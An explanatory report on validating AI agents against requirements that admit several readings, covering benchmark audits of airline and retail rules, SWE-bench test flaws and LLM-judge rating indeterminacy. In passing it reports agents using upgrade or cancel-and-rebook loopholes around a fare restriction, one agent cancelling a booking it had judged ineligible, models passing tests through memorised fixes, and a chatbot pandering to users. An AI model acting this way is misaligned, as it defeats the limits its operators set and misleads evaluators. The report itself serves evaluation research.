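# Validating AI behavior against several competing readings of the requirements

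## What does validation mean, and how can a requirement have competing readings?

In systems engineering, validation means checking that a system serves the people it is for. Engineers write down requirements for what the system must do, then judge the system against them. This works less well when a requirement has more than one defensible interpretation, because the same system can satisfy it under one interpretation and violate it under another. Developers of AI systems often face this problem because they describe much of the behavior they want in ordinary prose.

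### Requirements, verification and validation

A requirement is a statement of what a system must do or be that someone can use to judge the system. Engineers conventionally write it as a sentence with the word "shall". NASA's *System Engineering Handbook* describes how these sentences start as the expectations of stakeholders, the people and organizations with a legitimate interest in how the system behaves. Some stakeholders order or use the system, and others are only affected by it. Engineers collect and analyze these expectations and turn them into "shall" statements, preferably with numbers. In one example, NASA starts from a general function, that the device swiveling a rocket engine must control the vehicle's pitch and yaw, and works down to requirements such as a maximum swivel of 9 degrees, plus or minus 0.1 degree.

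In NASA's terms, engineers then verify the product by showing that it complies with each "shall" statement, and validate it by showing that it accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment, and so meets the expectations the requirements were meant to capture. INCOSE, the international professional body for systems engineers, phrases the two checks as "Did we build it right?" and "Did we build the right thing?" Both use test, analysis, inspection and demonstration, but verification compares the product with the approved set of requirements, while validation compares it with the concept of operations, an early description of how people will use the system.

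Usage is less settled than this suggests. Armstrong (2011), in *Validation*, compared textbooks, standards and agency manuals and found several definitions that do not fit together. The US Federal Aviation Administration confined validation to checking that requirements are correct and complete. In independent software checking, the word meant confirming that the finished software meets its requirements, which is close to what NASA calls verification. Much of the confusion clears up once one names the object under examination. It can be the requirement set or the finished product, and each can undergo both kinds of check, as in a scheme by Scukanec and van Gaasbeek that Armstrong reproduces:

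| | The requirement set | The finished product |
|---|---|---|
| **Verification** | Do the requirements meet basic quality criteria, such as being correct and complete? | Is there objective evidence that the product satisfies the requirements? |
| **Validation** | Are these the right requirements, given what the customer needs? | Does the product meet the customer's needs when typical operators use it in a typical environment? |

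Validation of the requirement set is easy to skip. Armstrong describes a review that was supposed to validate a requirement on the maximum delivery time of a message. The participants discussed whether it conflicted with a data reliability requirement that allowed some percentage of the data to be lost, since a message that never arrives has an infinite delivery time. This was a useful point about the quality of the requirements, but nobody considered whether the specified time made any difference to operations. NASA wants such questions answered before design begins, with every relevant stakeholder group looking for defects. It warns that designers who rely only on the text they receive may end up "implementing an unwanted solution to a different interpretation of the requirements."

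### Ambiguity, vagueness, silence and conflict

Four different defects can leave a builder or a tester unsure what a requirement set demands, and the repair is different for each.

A text is **ambiguous** if it has more than one reading, where a reading is a defensible interpretation precise enough to judge a given behavior. *Ambiguity in Requirements Engineering*, by Gervasi, Ferrari and colleagues, analyzes this sentence: "The system shall delete the user and send the notification within a month." The deadline may cover both actions or only the notification, so a system that sends the notification after a week but deletes the user after three months fails on the first reading and passes on the second. Even if the grammar is settled, "month" could mean 30 days, 31 days, or the time up to the same-numbered day of the next month, which needs a rule for dates such as January 30. Each of these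 meanings is definite, so someone has to choose one to resolve the ambiguity.

The engineering body IEEE considers a specification unambiguous only if every requirement in it has exactly one interpretation. Berry, Kamsties and Krieger (2003), in *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification*, explain that ambiguity can go unnoticed through "unconscious disambiguation", in which a reader takes the first meaning that comes to mind as the only one. Two programmers can then write connecting pieces of code based on different assumptions, each confident of having followed the specification. The meaning that comes to mind first depends partly on the reader. Nair and Anish (2026), in *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities*, give the example of a requirement that a system provide "real-time analytics" on server performance. A system administrator may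 expect fresh data every minute, a software engineer may think in milliseconds, and a business manager may be content with hourly or daily figures.

**Vagueness**, as Gervasi and colleagues describe it, is a case where the possible implementations form a continuum, so a system satisfies the requirement to some degree instead of simply passing or failing. The repair is to set a threshold. NASA's guidance for its software projects, for example, rewrites "The software shall process data quickly" as a requirement to process 1 GB of satellite data within 10 seconds under normal conditions. In practice, a vague term can also become ambiguous. "Real-time" is vague, and it becomes ambiguous once three stakeholders have each settled on a different point of the continuum and taken it for the meaning.

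**Silence** means that no requirement covers a case that arises. NASA attributes the loss of its Mars Polar Lander partly to software requirements that left out what to do if vibrations during landing triggered an early engine shutoff. There was no sentence to reinterpret, so someone would have had to notice the gap and write the missing requirement.

Two requirements **conflict** when each is clear by itself but they cannot both hold. Armstrong's message system may be an example, because no design can meet a time limit for every message on a link that sometimes loses data. Gervasi and colleagues point out that no implementation can satisfy an inconsistent specification, so the stakeholders have to change one of the requirements or give one priority. It helps to check first that the conflict is real. If the time limit applies only to messages that arrive, the two requirements are compatible,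 and the apparent conflict came from an ambiguity in the time limit requirement.

### Two readings of an airline's rules

The rules for a fictional airline in *τ²-Bench* (2025) include a case where two defensible readings require opposite actions. *τ²-Bench* is a benchmark (a standardized test) in which AI agents handle requests from simulated customers. The airline agent can book, change and cancel reservations, using a few pages of rules in plain English. One rule on changing flights reads: "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." A rule on changing cabins, which applies only if nobody has flown any part of the reservation yet, reads: "all reservations, including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights." If the new cabin costs more, the customer pays the difference.

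Now a customer with a basic economy reservation wants a different flight. The agent cannot change the flight as things stand. But it could first upgrade the reservation to economy, leaving the flights alone, and then change the flights of what is now an economy reservation. Is that allowed? Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, an audit of these rules and of how agents fared under them, sets out two readings:

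- On the **permanent-status reading**, a reservation sold as basic economy keeps its restrictions for good. The upgrade does not unlock flight changes, and the agent should refuse.
- On the **current-cabin reading**, the restriction depends on the cabin the reservation is in now. After the upgrade the ordinary rules for economy apply, and the agent may change the flight.

Both readings have arguments in their favor. If any customer can escape the ban in two steps, it has little effect, which favors the permanent-status reading. But the customer has by then paid the economy price, and economy reservations normally come with the right to change flights. The wording does not settle the question. Cao points out that even the phrase "without changing the flights" has two senses. It may be a condition on cabin changes, or it may be a remark that a cabin change need not involve a change of flight.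 The stricter sense does not clearly rule out the two-step route, because the first step changes only the cabin.

Cao calls this compositional ambiguity because each rule is clear in isolation, but the text leaves open whether an agent may apply them one after the other. It is also partly a case of silence, since one sentence about status after an upgrade would settle the question. Cao classifies a related case as silence proper because the text doesn't address whether an agent may get around the ban by cancelling a basic economy reservation and booking a new one. Neither case is a conflict between the two quoted rules, because an airline could follow both rules under either reading.

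An agent that upgrades the reservation and then changes the flight passes on the current-cabin reading and fails on the permanent-status reading, which makes the verdict reading-dependent. If the customer asked for both steps, the verdict on a refusal is reading-dependent too. The refusal fails on the current-cabin reading, because the rules then allow the request, and passes on the permanent-status reading. A human employee in doubt could ask a supervisor, or might know how the airline handles such requests, but the agent has little to go on beyond the text. The booking software does not catch mistakes either, because it does not check flight changes against the rules.

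### What a policy is, and how to judge one

In AI research, a policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions. It can be written as π(a | h), the probability that the system takes action *a* given the history *h*. For the airline agent, *h* contains the rule text, the conversation so far and the results of any database lookups, while *a* is either the next message to the customer or a command to the booking software. Cao and the benchmark also use "policy" for the written rules, which in the AI research sense are only part of the policy's input.

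In conventional software, a programmer would have written a line of code that looks up either the original cabin or the current one, and a reviewer could find that line and know which reading the program follows. A language model's policy instead comes from training, which adjusts a very large number of numerical parameters until the outputs score well, so there is no such line to find. Some researchers study the internals of these models directly, but the practical way to answer a question like this one is to put the agent in many situations and record what it does. Faisandier and Adcock's *System Validation* describes validation as a black-box activity, in which one applies inputs and sees whether the expected effect follows, and contrasts it with the glass-box view typical of verification. For a learned policy, much of the verification has to be black-box as well.

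An agent's behavior is imperfect evidence of which reading it follows. An agent that refuses the flight change may be following the permanent-status reading, or it may not have considered the upgrade. Because π assigns probabilities, the same agent can also act on one reading in one run and on the other in the next, so a single trial establishes little about which reading, if either, its policy consistently follows.

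### Requirements hold together, readings are alternatives

A set of requirements follows a different logic from a set of readings, although both look like a list of statements to check. The airline's rule text also requires the agent to list the details of any change and get an explicit "yes" from the customer before making it. The airline wants the agent to follow both this rule and the restriction on basic economy. In general, a system complies with requirements R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ only if it satisfies every one of them, so doing well on some does not make up for failing another.

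The readings r₁, r₂, …, rₖ of a single requirement are alternatives. Perhaps only one of them, r\*, is what the author meant, and the system should satisfy that one, but the tester doesn't know which one it is. A system that satisfies all *k* readings is correct whichever one is r\*, and sometimes this is possible. Millisecond updates would presumably satisfy all three stakeholders who wanted "real-time" analytics, though two of them had no reason to pay for that speed. In the airline case it is impossible, because the agent either changes the flight or does not.

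Testers make errors when they confuse the two kinds of list. If they treat the airline's two readings as joint requirements, they will conclude that the airline demands the impossible, when it may want something simple that it failed to write down. Treating joint requirements as alternatives will lead them to pass an agent that asks for confirmation and then breaks the fare rules.

There may be no single r\*, hence the "perhaps" above. The author of the cabin rule may never have thought about upgrades followed by flight changes, in which case there is no intention to discover and somebody has to choose a reading. Gervasi and colleagues observe that a stakeholder may use a vague term because they have no preference. Different stakeholders may also intend different readings. If the airline's revenue department insists on permanent status, its customer-service department insists on the current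 cabin, and both have a legitimate say, then the readings are conflicting requirements, and closer study of the text will not resolve the conflict. These situations plausibly call for different acceptance criteria (the conditions for a pass, fixed before testing) and for traceability, here a record of which reading each test assumes.

### Why AI developers face the problem

The problem is larger for developers of general-purpose AI models than for the fictional airline. Several of these developers publish behavior specifications, which state how a model should behave. OpenAI calls its document a model spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. These documents have to guide a model through a far wider range of requests than a booking agent receives, including many that the developers did not foresee.

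As in other engineering, specification means stating what behavior the developer wants, and validation means checking that this behavior is what users, the developer or society need. Even when only one person's fixed preference matters, a slightly inaccurate statement of it can produce the wrong system if training optimizes for the literal wording. For example, a chatbot trained to give answers that users approve of can learn to pander to their opinions. When there are many stakeholders, they also disagree about how an AI system should behave, so knowing exactly what one of them meant would not settle what the others are owed.

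Some boundaries are also hard for anyone to draw. Certain biology lab protocols are useful for both harmless and harmful experiments. A rule against assisting dangerous research could reasonably cover all requests for such a protocol, or only those with some sign of bad intent. A model that answers a student's innocent question about such a protocol would pass under the narrower reading and fail under the broader one.

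## What goes wrong when a test accepts only one reading?

Most automated tests of AI agents rely on an answer key. For each task, somebody decides in advance what a correct agent would do, and software compares the agent's work with that decision. This works as long as the requirements have only one reading. When they have two, whoever wrote the key has picked one, perhaps without noticing, and an agent that follows the other fails. Part of the agent's score then depends on whether it happens to choose the same reading.

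### An audit of one benchmark's rules

The airline test in *τ²-Bench* accepts only one reading of its rules. Each task has a list of "gold" actions, and the scoring software checks whether the booking database ends up in the state those actions would have produced. In a September 2026 audit, Cao examined the written rules behind these answer keys for the 50 airline tasks and for another 114 tasks in which an agent handles orders at an online shop.

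In the first stage of the audit, Cao examined only the rules, not what agents did. This meant going through them clause by clause, with AI tools suggesting candidates, and asking four questions about each clause. Does it cover the situation at all? Does it deal with edge cases, such as a change that costs nothing? Is it clear how it combines with other clauses? Does it depend on an unstated assumption?

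The second stage starts from failed runs. A task counts as affected if the agent relied on a particular clause, that clause is ambiguous or doesn't cover the situation, and a competent human employee could defend the same decision. Cao excluded failures caused by a clear procedural mistake or by a simulated customer who strayed from the script. Cao also excluded tasks whose answer key is wrong on every reading, because they need a new key rather than a change to the rule.

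Cao sorted the gaps into five kinds:

- **Scope gap:** the rules say nothing about a scenario, such as cancelling and rebooking.
- **Silence on an edge case:** a clause covers the topic but leaves out a boundary condition.
- **Conflicting clauses:** two clear rules contradict each other.
- **Implicit precondition:** a rule depends on something the text never defines. One clause allows cancellation if the customer booked "within the last 24 hrs", without saying from which moment the hours run.
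- **Compositional ambiguity:** the kind of gap described earlier, as with the upgrade followed by a flight change.

The catalog has 17 gaps, 15 in the airline rules and two in the retail rules. None involves conflicting clauses, because the only candidate turned out to be an error in the answer key.

To see whether the gaps affected scores, Cao used 1,968 runs, with three models (OpenAI's GPT-5, Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3) each attempting every task four times. The gaps affected scores on seven of the 50 airline tasks and none of the retail tasks. The last three columns show each model's successful runs out of four.

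| Task | What the rules leave open | Answer in the key | GPT-5 | Kimi | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Whether a customer with a delayed flight must change or cancel before receiving a certificate | Issue the certificate | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 27 | The same | Issue the certificate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Whether to offer compensation to an eligible customer who has not clearly asked to change or cancel | Offer nothing | 4 | 3 | 2 |
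| 13 | Whether cancelling and rebooking is a legitimate way around a ban on changes | Refuse, and transfer to a human | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 29 | The same | Change the flights | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 32 | Whether a cabin upgrade unlocks flight changes | Upgrade, then change the flights | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 45 | The same | Refuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |

In Task 27, a customer complains about a delayed flight but does not want to change or cancel the booking. The rules let the agent offer a certificate "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". This clause can be read strictly, as making the change or cancellation a precondition, or leniently, as only describing the usual order of events. The answer key followed the lenient reading, so the agent had to issue a $150 certificate to pass. In one run, GPT-5 read the clause strictly, so it changed the flights and then issued the $150 certificate.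 The scoring software recorded every required action as done but gave the run a zero, because the flight change had left the database in a different state from the one in the key.

In tests of this design, an agent is much less likely to pass if it takes an extra action that changes the database. *SABER* (2025), an analysis of agent failures on the original τ-bench, found that each additional deviation in the number of such actions reduced the odds of success on airline tasks by 55% to 92%, depending on the model. If two readings call for different changes to a booking, agents that follow them will therefore almost always receive different scores.

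Agents succeeded in 37% of runs on the seven affected tasks and 51% of runs on the others. GPT-5 succeeded in 32.1% of runs on the affected tasks and 64.5% of runs on the others, while Kimi and Mistral did only about five percentage points worse on the affected tasks. Removing the seven tasks raises GPT-5's overall score from 60.0% to 64.5% and the other two models' scores by less than one point each, so GPT-5's lead over Kimi grows from 12.5 to 16.2 points.

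Cao argues that this pattern suggests ambiguity rather than mere difficulty, because harder tasks should hurt the strongest model least. Models were also less consistent across repeated runs of the affected tasks. The variance across four runs averaged 0.110 on those tasks and 0.068 on the others, where 0 means all four runs agreed and 0.25 means they split evenly.

### How much can seven tasks establish?

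These averages are based on little data. Each model ran the affected tasks only 28 times, and the seven tasks involve four disputed points. Eight of GPT-5's 19 failures involve the certificate clause alone. If the benchmark's designers had chosen different tasks, the gap could have been much larger or smaller.

Part of the gap also comes from the method. A task could be confirmed as affected only if at least one run had failed on it, but the comparison group can include tasks that every run passed. This would lower the affected group's success rate even if ambiguity had no effect.

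Some of the failures have nothing to do with competing readings. Seven of Kimi's 16 failures on the affected tasks came on Tasks 2 and 27, where tool errors or missing data ended the run before the certificate question could be settled. Mistral failed Task 45 three times without raising the upgrade. In one of those runs it concluded that the booking did not qualify for cancellation and then cancelled it anyway, which is wrong on any reading.

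The largest judgment call is what counts as a defensible reading. Cao used written criteria but acknowledges that the judgment is subjective, and others have judged similar cases differently. A Princeton University site that ranks agents hosts a cleaned version of the original τ-bench airline test. Its page *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists "issuing certificates without required preconditions" among the answer keys that contradict the rules. On that view, the strict reading of such a clause is correct and the answer key is simply wrong. Another page on the site, *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*, lists 24 of the 50 original tasks as having known problems in grading or specification, a much broader category than Cao's.

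The disagreement over whether the clause is ambiguous matters less for judging the agents than for fixing the test. GPT-5 withheld the certificate in seven of its eight runs on Tasks 2 and 27. Those runs were marked as failures, although their reading was defensible if the clause is ambiguous and correct if it is clear. The rule needs rewriting if the clause is ambiguous; otherwise, only the answer key needs correcting.

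More direct evidence that the wording of the rules drove some of the behavior comes from Anthropic's testing of its model Claude Opus 4.5 on this benchmark. The model used both the upgrade route and the cancel-and-rebook route, which lowered its score. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, quotes the company's report that the model stopped using these loopholes after Anthropic made the rule text more explicit, stating that the intent was to prevent any path to a modification. This was a small intervention on one model, but it tested the effect of changing the text, which an audit of existing runs can't do.

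### Why the retail tasks escaped

The retail rules have gaps too. Under one rule, the tools for exchanging or modifying an order "can only be called once per order", but it is unclear whether a failed attempt counts. It is also unclear whether a customer who has modified an order can later cancel or return it. Neither gap affected any score, because the shop's software settles both questions. Once an agent modifies an order, the order's status is no longer plain "pending" and the software rejects further changes, so the agent can't act on the more permissive reading.

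Cao attributes the contrast to two factors. First, the airline rules are more complicated. Whether a customer can cancel depends on several alternative conditions, and cabin class, insurance and membership status matter in more than one procedure. Second, the booking software enforces less. It has 18 checks on the agent's inputs, compared with 32 in the shop's software, and the airline rules include a warning to the agent that the software does not check eligibility for cancellation or compensation. Complicated rules are plausibly harder to build into software, which leaves more of the interpretation to the agent. With only two domains to compare, though, Cao cannot separate the effect of complexity from that of weak enforcement.

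Software checks of this kind make scores more consistent, but they don't show which reading the shop wanted. The programmer who wrote the check chose one, and the benchmark can't reveal whether that choice was good.

Retail rules can also have more than one reasonable reading. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from ambiguities in Amazon's public return rules, such as the requirement that items be in "unused condition". It contains 40 return requests, each with at least two defensible outcomes and each paired with ten simulated customers. The four models tested often reached different outcomes in identical scenarios, and each model agreed with itself more than with the others, which suggests that each has a consistent way of interpreting the rules. Two people who marked the plausible outcomes for ten of the requests also disagreed substantially. Because the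 researchers selected the requests for their ambiguity, the results can't show how often the problem arises in ordinary returns.

### Repairs that left the rules alone

In March 2026 Sierra, the company that maintains the benchmark, released τ³-bench, with revisions to 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven that Cao identified. If the two selections were independent, the chance of this would be 1.6%. They probably weren't fully independent, since any reviewer is likely to notice tasks that agents often fail. The overlap is better evidence that these tasks were faulty than that they were ambiguous, because Sierra put four of the seven under loophole prevention and classified the rest as incorrect actions or ambiguous user instructions.

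Sierra rewrote the simulated customers' instructions and the answer keys but left the airline and retail rules unchanged. In the certificate tasks, the customer now firmly refuses to change or cancel, and the key no longer includes a certificate. The new key follows the strict reading, which reverses the original. Cao takes the reversal as a sign that the clause is ambiguous, since two informed groups read it in opposite ways.

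The repairs gave the two upgrade tasks opposite answers. In Task 32, the customer now asks for an upgrade and then, separately, for a change of flights, and the correct agent does both. In Task 45, the customer will not upgrade under any circumstances, and the correct agent refuses the flight change. Cao considers this the sharpest inconsistency in the repairs because the same clause governs both tasks, yet the workaround is correct in only one.

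That is somewhat too strong, because both answers are right on the current-cabin reading: a customer who upgrades may change flights, and a customer who refuses to upgrade may not. The repaired Task 32 commits the benchmark to this reading without this being stated, and the repaired Task 45 no longer tests the question. The original answer keys were harder to reconcile. One had the agent upgrade a customer and then change the flight, but under the other, GPT-5 lost credit for suggesting and carrying out the same steps for a different customer.

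Cao proposes fixing this by adding a rule that agents should not suggest an upgrade as a way around a restriction unless the customer explicitly asks for it. This gives the intended answer in both tasks and would also apply to future ones. But if a customer upgraded last week for a better seat and now wants a different flight, the agent has suggested nothing, and it is still unclear from the rules whether the booking counts as basic economy.

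Rewriting a customer's instructions so that every reading leads to the same answer is a reasonable way to get a fair score. But the test then no longer covers the ambiguity, which real customers can still run into.

### Hidden tests that enforce unstated details

Programming benchmarks are also exposed to this problem, even though a program either passes its tests or doesn't. The tests are an interpretation of what somebody asked for. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how much the tests can differ from the request.

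SWE-bench gives a model a real problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code from before the problem was fixed, and the model has to write a fix. The tests are hidden from the model and come from the fix that the project's programmers adopted. In the original benchmark, released in 2023, many reports allowed several interpretations but their tests accepted only one. In 2024 OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

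That review missed many flaws. OpenAI later audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team checked any issue they raised. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138 problems.

The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that is too narrow because it requires an implementation detail the report never mentions. In one problem, users of a tool that draws diagrams of code wanted it to take account of Python's type hints. The project's own fix included a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name. A model that solves the problem with a function of another name fails before the tests run.

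In another 18.8% the tests were too wide: they checked for functions the description left out. For example, one set of changes to a mathematics library fixed three problems. The benchmark's description covers only one of them but the tests cover all three, so models often made the requested correction and still failed. In terms of the defects described earlier, the description omits requirements and the tests add them without disclosing them.

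A model that has memorized the answer can pass such a test even when a sensible interpretation of the request would fail. The projects are public, and OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning referred to the project having added such a parameter around that time.

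The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a model struggled with them. It corresponds to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If a model could solve none of those 82 from the description alone, it would score at most about 84% without prior exposure to them, and the leading score at the time was already 80.9%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which it calls "not perfect".

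Faulty tests do not necessarily change which model scores higher. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks. Some defects came from poorly specified instructions or tests, and others from outside software that had changed since the benchmark was released. Repairing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 percentage points but left their ranking almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.958. After the repairs, no task remained that every agent failed, according to Terminal-Bench (2026).

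Cao's results fit this pattern, since removing the affected tasks changes the gaps between the three models' scores but not their order. Someone choosing the best of several agents may therefore get the right answer from a flawed test. The flaws matter more to someone deciding whether one agent is good enough, because that decision depends on comparing the agent's absolute score with a fixed pass mark.

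### Forcing a judge to choose

One response to these problems is to drop the answer key and have a judge, usually another language model for large test sets, assess each result. Borkakoty and colleagues did this for their return requests, asking model judges whether the rules supported the agent's decision instead of whether it was the correct one. But somebody then has to check the judge, normally by comparing its ratings with people's, and people may not agree. In that study, pairs of human raters gave exactly the same score on a five-point scale only 23% of the time on average, although 72% of their scores were within a point of each other.

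Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) show in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that the usual comparison can favor the wrong judge. They use "rating indeterminacy" to mean that the rating criteria have several valid interpretations, so one rater may consider more than one rating correct. This differs from disagreement between raters because a single moderator may think a comment is toxic on one understanding of "toxic" and harmless on another, and find both reasonable.

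Most rating tasks use forced choice, in which the rater must pick one option. The alternative is to ask for a response set, meaning every option that could reasonably apply. For a yes-or-no question about toxicity, the possible response sets are "yes" alone, "no" alone, and both.

A forced choice loses information that nobody can recover from the answers afterwards. Here are two invented groups of raters looking at the same comment:

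| | Only "yes" is reasonable | Only "no" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Choose "yes" if forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40% | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Group B | 10% | 30% | 60% | 40% |

In Group B, the raters who find both answers reasonable split evenly when forced to choose, which adds 30 percentage points to each side. The two groups' forced answers are identical, but 70% of Group B would accept "toxic" as a reasonable rating, compared with 40% of Group A. If a website removes any comment that at least half of raters would accept as toxic, it should remove this one based on Group B's ratings and keep it based on Group A's.

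This can be written as a short formula. Let *p* be the share of raters who choose "yes" when forced, and let β be the probability that a rater who chose "no" would also have accepted "yes". The share who accept "yes" is then

*p* + β(1 − *p*).

For Group A, β is 0, so the result is 0.4. For Group B, β is 0.5, so the result is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. Forced choices reveal *p* but not β. Guerdan and colleagues prove more generally that, under their model of how people rate, one can work out the distribution of response sets from forced choices only if the task tells raters what to do when several options seem right. Adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable would meet this condition.

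The lost information distorts the choice of judge because models and people may break ties differently. A judge might agree with human raters about exactly which comments are open to both ratings, but if people tend to answer "yes" in those cases and the judge answers "no", it will look poor under forced choice. Another judge that interprets the comments less accurately but also tends to answer "yes" can look better.

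Guerdan and colleagues selected judges by various measures of agreement with people, then used them for two practical tasks: deciding which outputs to block and estimating how common a property such as toxicity is. The experiments covered 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. They report that judges selected by the standard forced-choice method performed as much as 31% worse than those selected with response sets. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered eight models, Mistral Small was the best judge on a toxicity task when measured against response sets, but the forced-choice method ranked it second to last.

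The 31% is the worst case, and it depends on a simulation. The existing datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers did not know the human value of β. They constructed human response sets using a range of values, taken from how the language models behaved when given both kinds of question. In the earlier version, a forced-choice method that kept the full spread of human answers, instead of reducing them to a majority vote, did nearly as well as response sets until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. The benefit of switching to response sets therefore depends on how often people see more than one answer as acceptable.

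Testers can find that out without starting over. In the earlier version's experiments, 100 items with both kinds of rating were enough to estimate the missing quantity and select judges almost as well as with complete response sets. The extra ratings take more effort, because people have to consider each option separately instead of stopping at the first one that seems right.

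## How do engineers find ambiguity and conflict in a set of requirements?

Engineers try to validate requirements before building anything, because the later they find a mistake, the more work they have to redo. Some defects are visible in a single sentence, but others appear only when several people compare how they understood a sentence, or when someone works out what two requirements together imply in an unusual situation.

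### Reviewing requirements before there is a system

NASA's *SWE-055* makes the project manager responsible for validating software requirements. Under the accompanying guidance, reviewers check the requirements for completeness, consistency, validity, realism, ambiguity and verifiability. The reviewers should include the customer, the developers and the people responsible for connecting systems, since each group reads the requirements from a different perspective. They list the problems they find and agree on an action for each.

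Besides reading the document, a team can let users try a prototype, or sketch the screens on paper if there is no money for one. It can also go through the requirements from each stakeholder's viewpoint and note where the viewpoints clash. Writing test cases at this stage also helps, because the writer has to work out exactly how the system will operate. For example, someone drafting a test about upgrading a basic economy ticket and then changing the flight would have to decide which answer is right. This can expose the gap in the airline's rules, although the benchmark's designers wrote such tests and still left the rule unsettled.

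NASA's list of common difficulties includes getting stakeholders with different views to agree on one version of a requirement, and forgetting to validate again when the requirements change.

### Why sound requirements can make a bad set

INCOSE's *Guide to Writing Requirements* (2023) has one list of criteria for individual requirements and another for sets of requirements. The international standard on the subject, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), makes the same division. INCOSE says a set should be complete, consistent, feasible, comprehensible, able to be validated, and correct, meaning it accurately represents the needs behind it.

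The need for the second list is clearest for feasibility. INCOSE gives ten requirements for a laptop, including that it weigh less than 0.9 kg, store a terabyte, survive a one-meter drop, withstand temperatures of plus or minus 50°C and cost less than $900. Each looks achievable on its own, but a reviewer who approves them one by one never considers whether one laptop can meet all ten, which is much harder to judge.

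A consistent set of requirements contains no conflicts or duplicates and uses terms and units the same way throughout. An inconsistent set can be ambiguous even if every sentence in it is clear. Suppose one airline rule uses "passenger" for the person who paid and another uses it for the person who flies. Someone who reads both rules can't tell whether a mother may cancel the ticket she bought for her son. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter through a similar mismatch. The interface documentation specified metric units, but the ground software supplied data in English units. NASA says that validating the requirements could have prevented the loss.

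INCOSE recommends checking completeness by comparing the set of requirements with the needs it came from, then working through misuse, breakdowns and other abnormal conditions. Engineers can add an "else" clause to cover conditions they failed to foresee. For example, an airline might tell its agent to transfer any case outside the rules to a human. The stakeholders still have to agree that they want this, and the clause helps only if the agent recognizes that a case is outside the rules.

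A comprehensible set of requirements makes clear what people expect of the system and how it fits into the larger system around it. A list of clear sentences may not do this if it leaves out the context and the reasons. A set can be validated if someone can show that meeting it would achieve the stakeholders' goals within the limits of cost, schedule and law. Engineers could measure the delivery time of Armstrong's message system precisely, but the system's reviewers never asked whether that time mattered to operations.

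By INCOSE's definitions, a set of requirements that contains a conflict is also infeasible, hard to comprehend and impossible to validate. Conflicts are difficult to spot in a large set, particularly when the conflicting requirements are far apart. INCOSE suggests grouping similar requirements, sharing one glossary, and recording links between requirements that depend on each other so that nobody changes one and forgets the other.

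### Which ambiguities are dangerous?

INCOSE and IEEE both say that each requirement must have only one interpretation. An engineer could never finish removing every possible second meaning, because almost any sentence with a pronoun has several nouns the pronoun could refer to. Readers usually settle on the same noun without effort.

*Identifying Nocuous Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements* (Chantree, 2007) proposed a way to find *nocuous*, or harmful, ambiguities. An ambiguity is nocuous if people differ widely in how they read the text, and *innocuous* if they largely agree. Chantree's supervisors, Anne de Roeck, Bashar Nuseibeh and Alistair Willis, later extended the idea with Hui Yang.

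On this account, whether a text is ambiguous depends on who is reading it. Engineers who know a product well may all understand a sentence the same way, while a translator working on the user manual understands it differently. The sentence is innocuous for the engineers alone but becomes nocuous once the translator joins the group. So the way to measure ambiguity is to ask several people what they think the text means.

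The *certainty* of a reading is the share of judges who chose it. An analyst sets an ambiguity threshold, τ, and treats a phrase as nocuous if no reading has a certainty above τ. Raising τ makes the test stricter, because more judges have to agree before a phrase counts as innocuous.

Two datasets show how this works. Yang, de Roeck and colleagues (2010), in *A Methodology for Automatic Identification of Nocuous Ambiguity*, used Chantree's collection of 138 phrases from requirements documents in which the scope of a word such as "and" or "or" is unclear. Seventeen computing professionals judged them and could answer that a phrase was ambiguous. Yang, de Roeck and colleagues (2011), in *Analysing Anaphoric Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements*, studied 200 uses of pronouns from 11 requirements documents. They recruited 38 judges, all academics, research students or software developers,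 and had at least 13 people judge each case. Here are four examples from the two datasets:

| Text | Judges' answers | Highest certainty | τ = 0.7 | τ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A prototype exists for this process and it will be examined for reuse" | All 13 took "it" to be the prototype | 100% | Innocuous | Innocuous |
| "security and privacy requirements" | 12 applied "requirements" to both words, 1 only to "privacy"; 4 said ambiguous | 71% | Innocuous | Nocuous |
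| "The MANUAL schema models the system behavior when it is in manual override mode" | 7 took "it" to be the schema, 6 the system behavior | 54% | Nocuous | Nocuous |
| "electrical characteristics and interface" | 4 applied "electrical" to both nouns, 4 only to the first; 9 said ambiguous | 24% | Nocuous | Nocuous |

The last two phrases are both nocuous, but they would probably cause different kinds of trouble. Nine of the 17 judges noticed that "electrical characteristics and interface" was unclear, so in a real project somebody would be likely to ask. All 13 judges of the manual schema phrase chose an answer, although they could have said they were unsure. Chantree calls it an unacknowledged ambiguity when readers settle on a meaning without noticing that there are others. If a reviewer asks whether everybody understands such a sentence, they may well all say yes.

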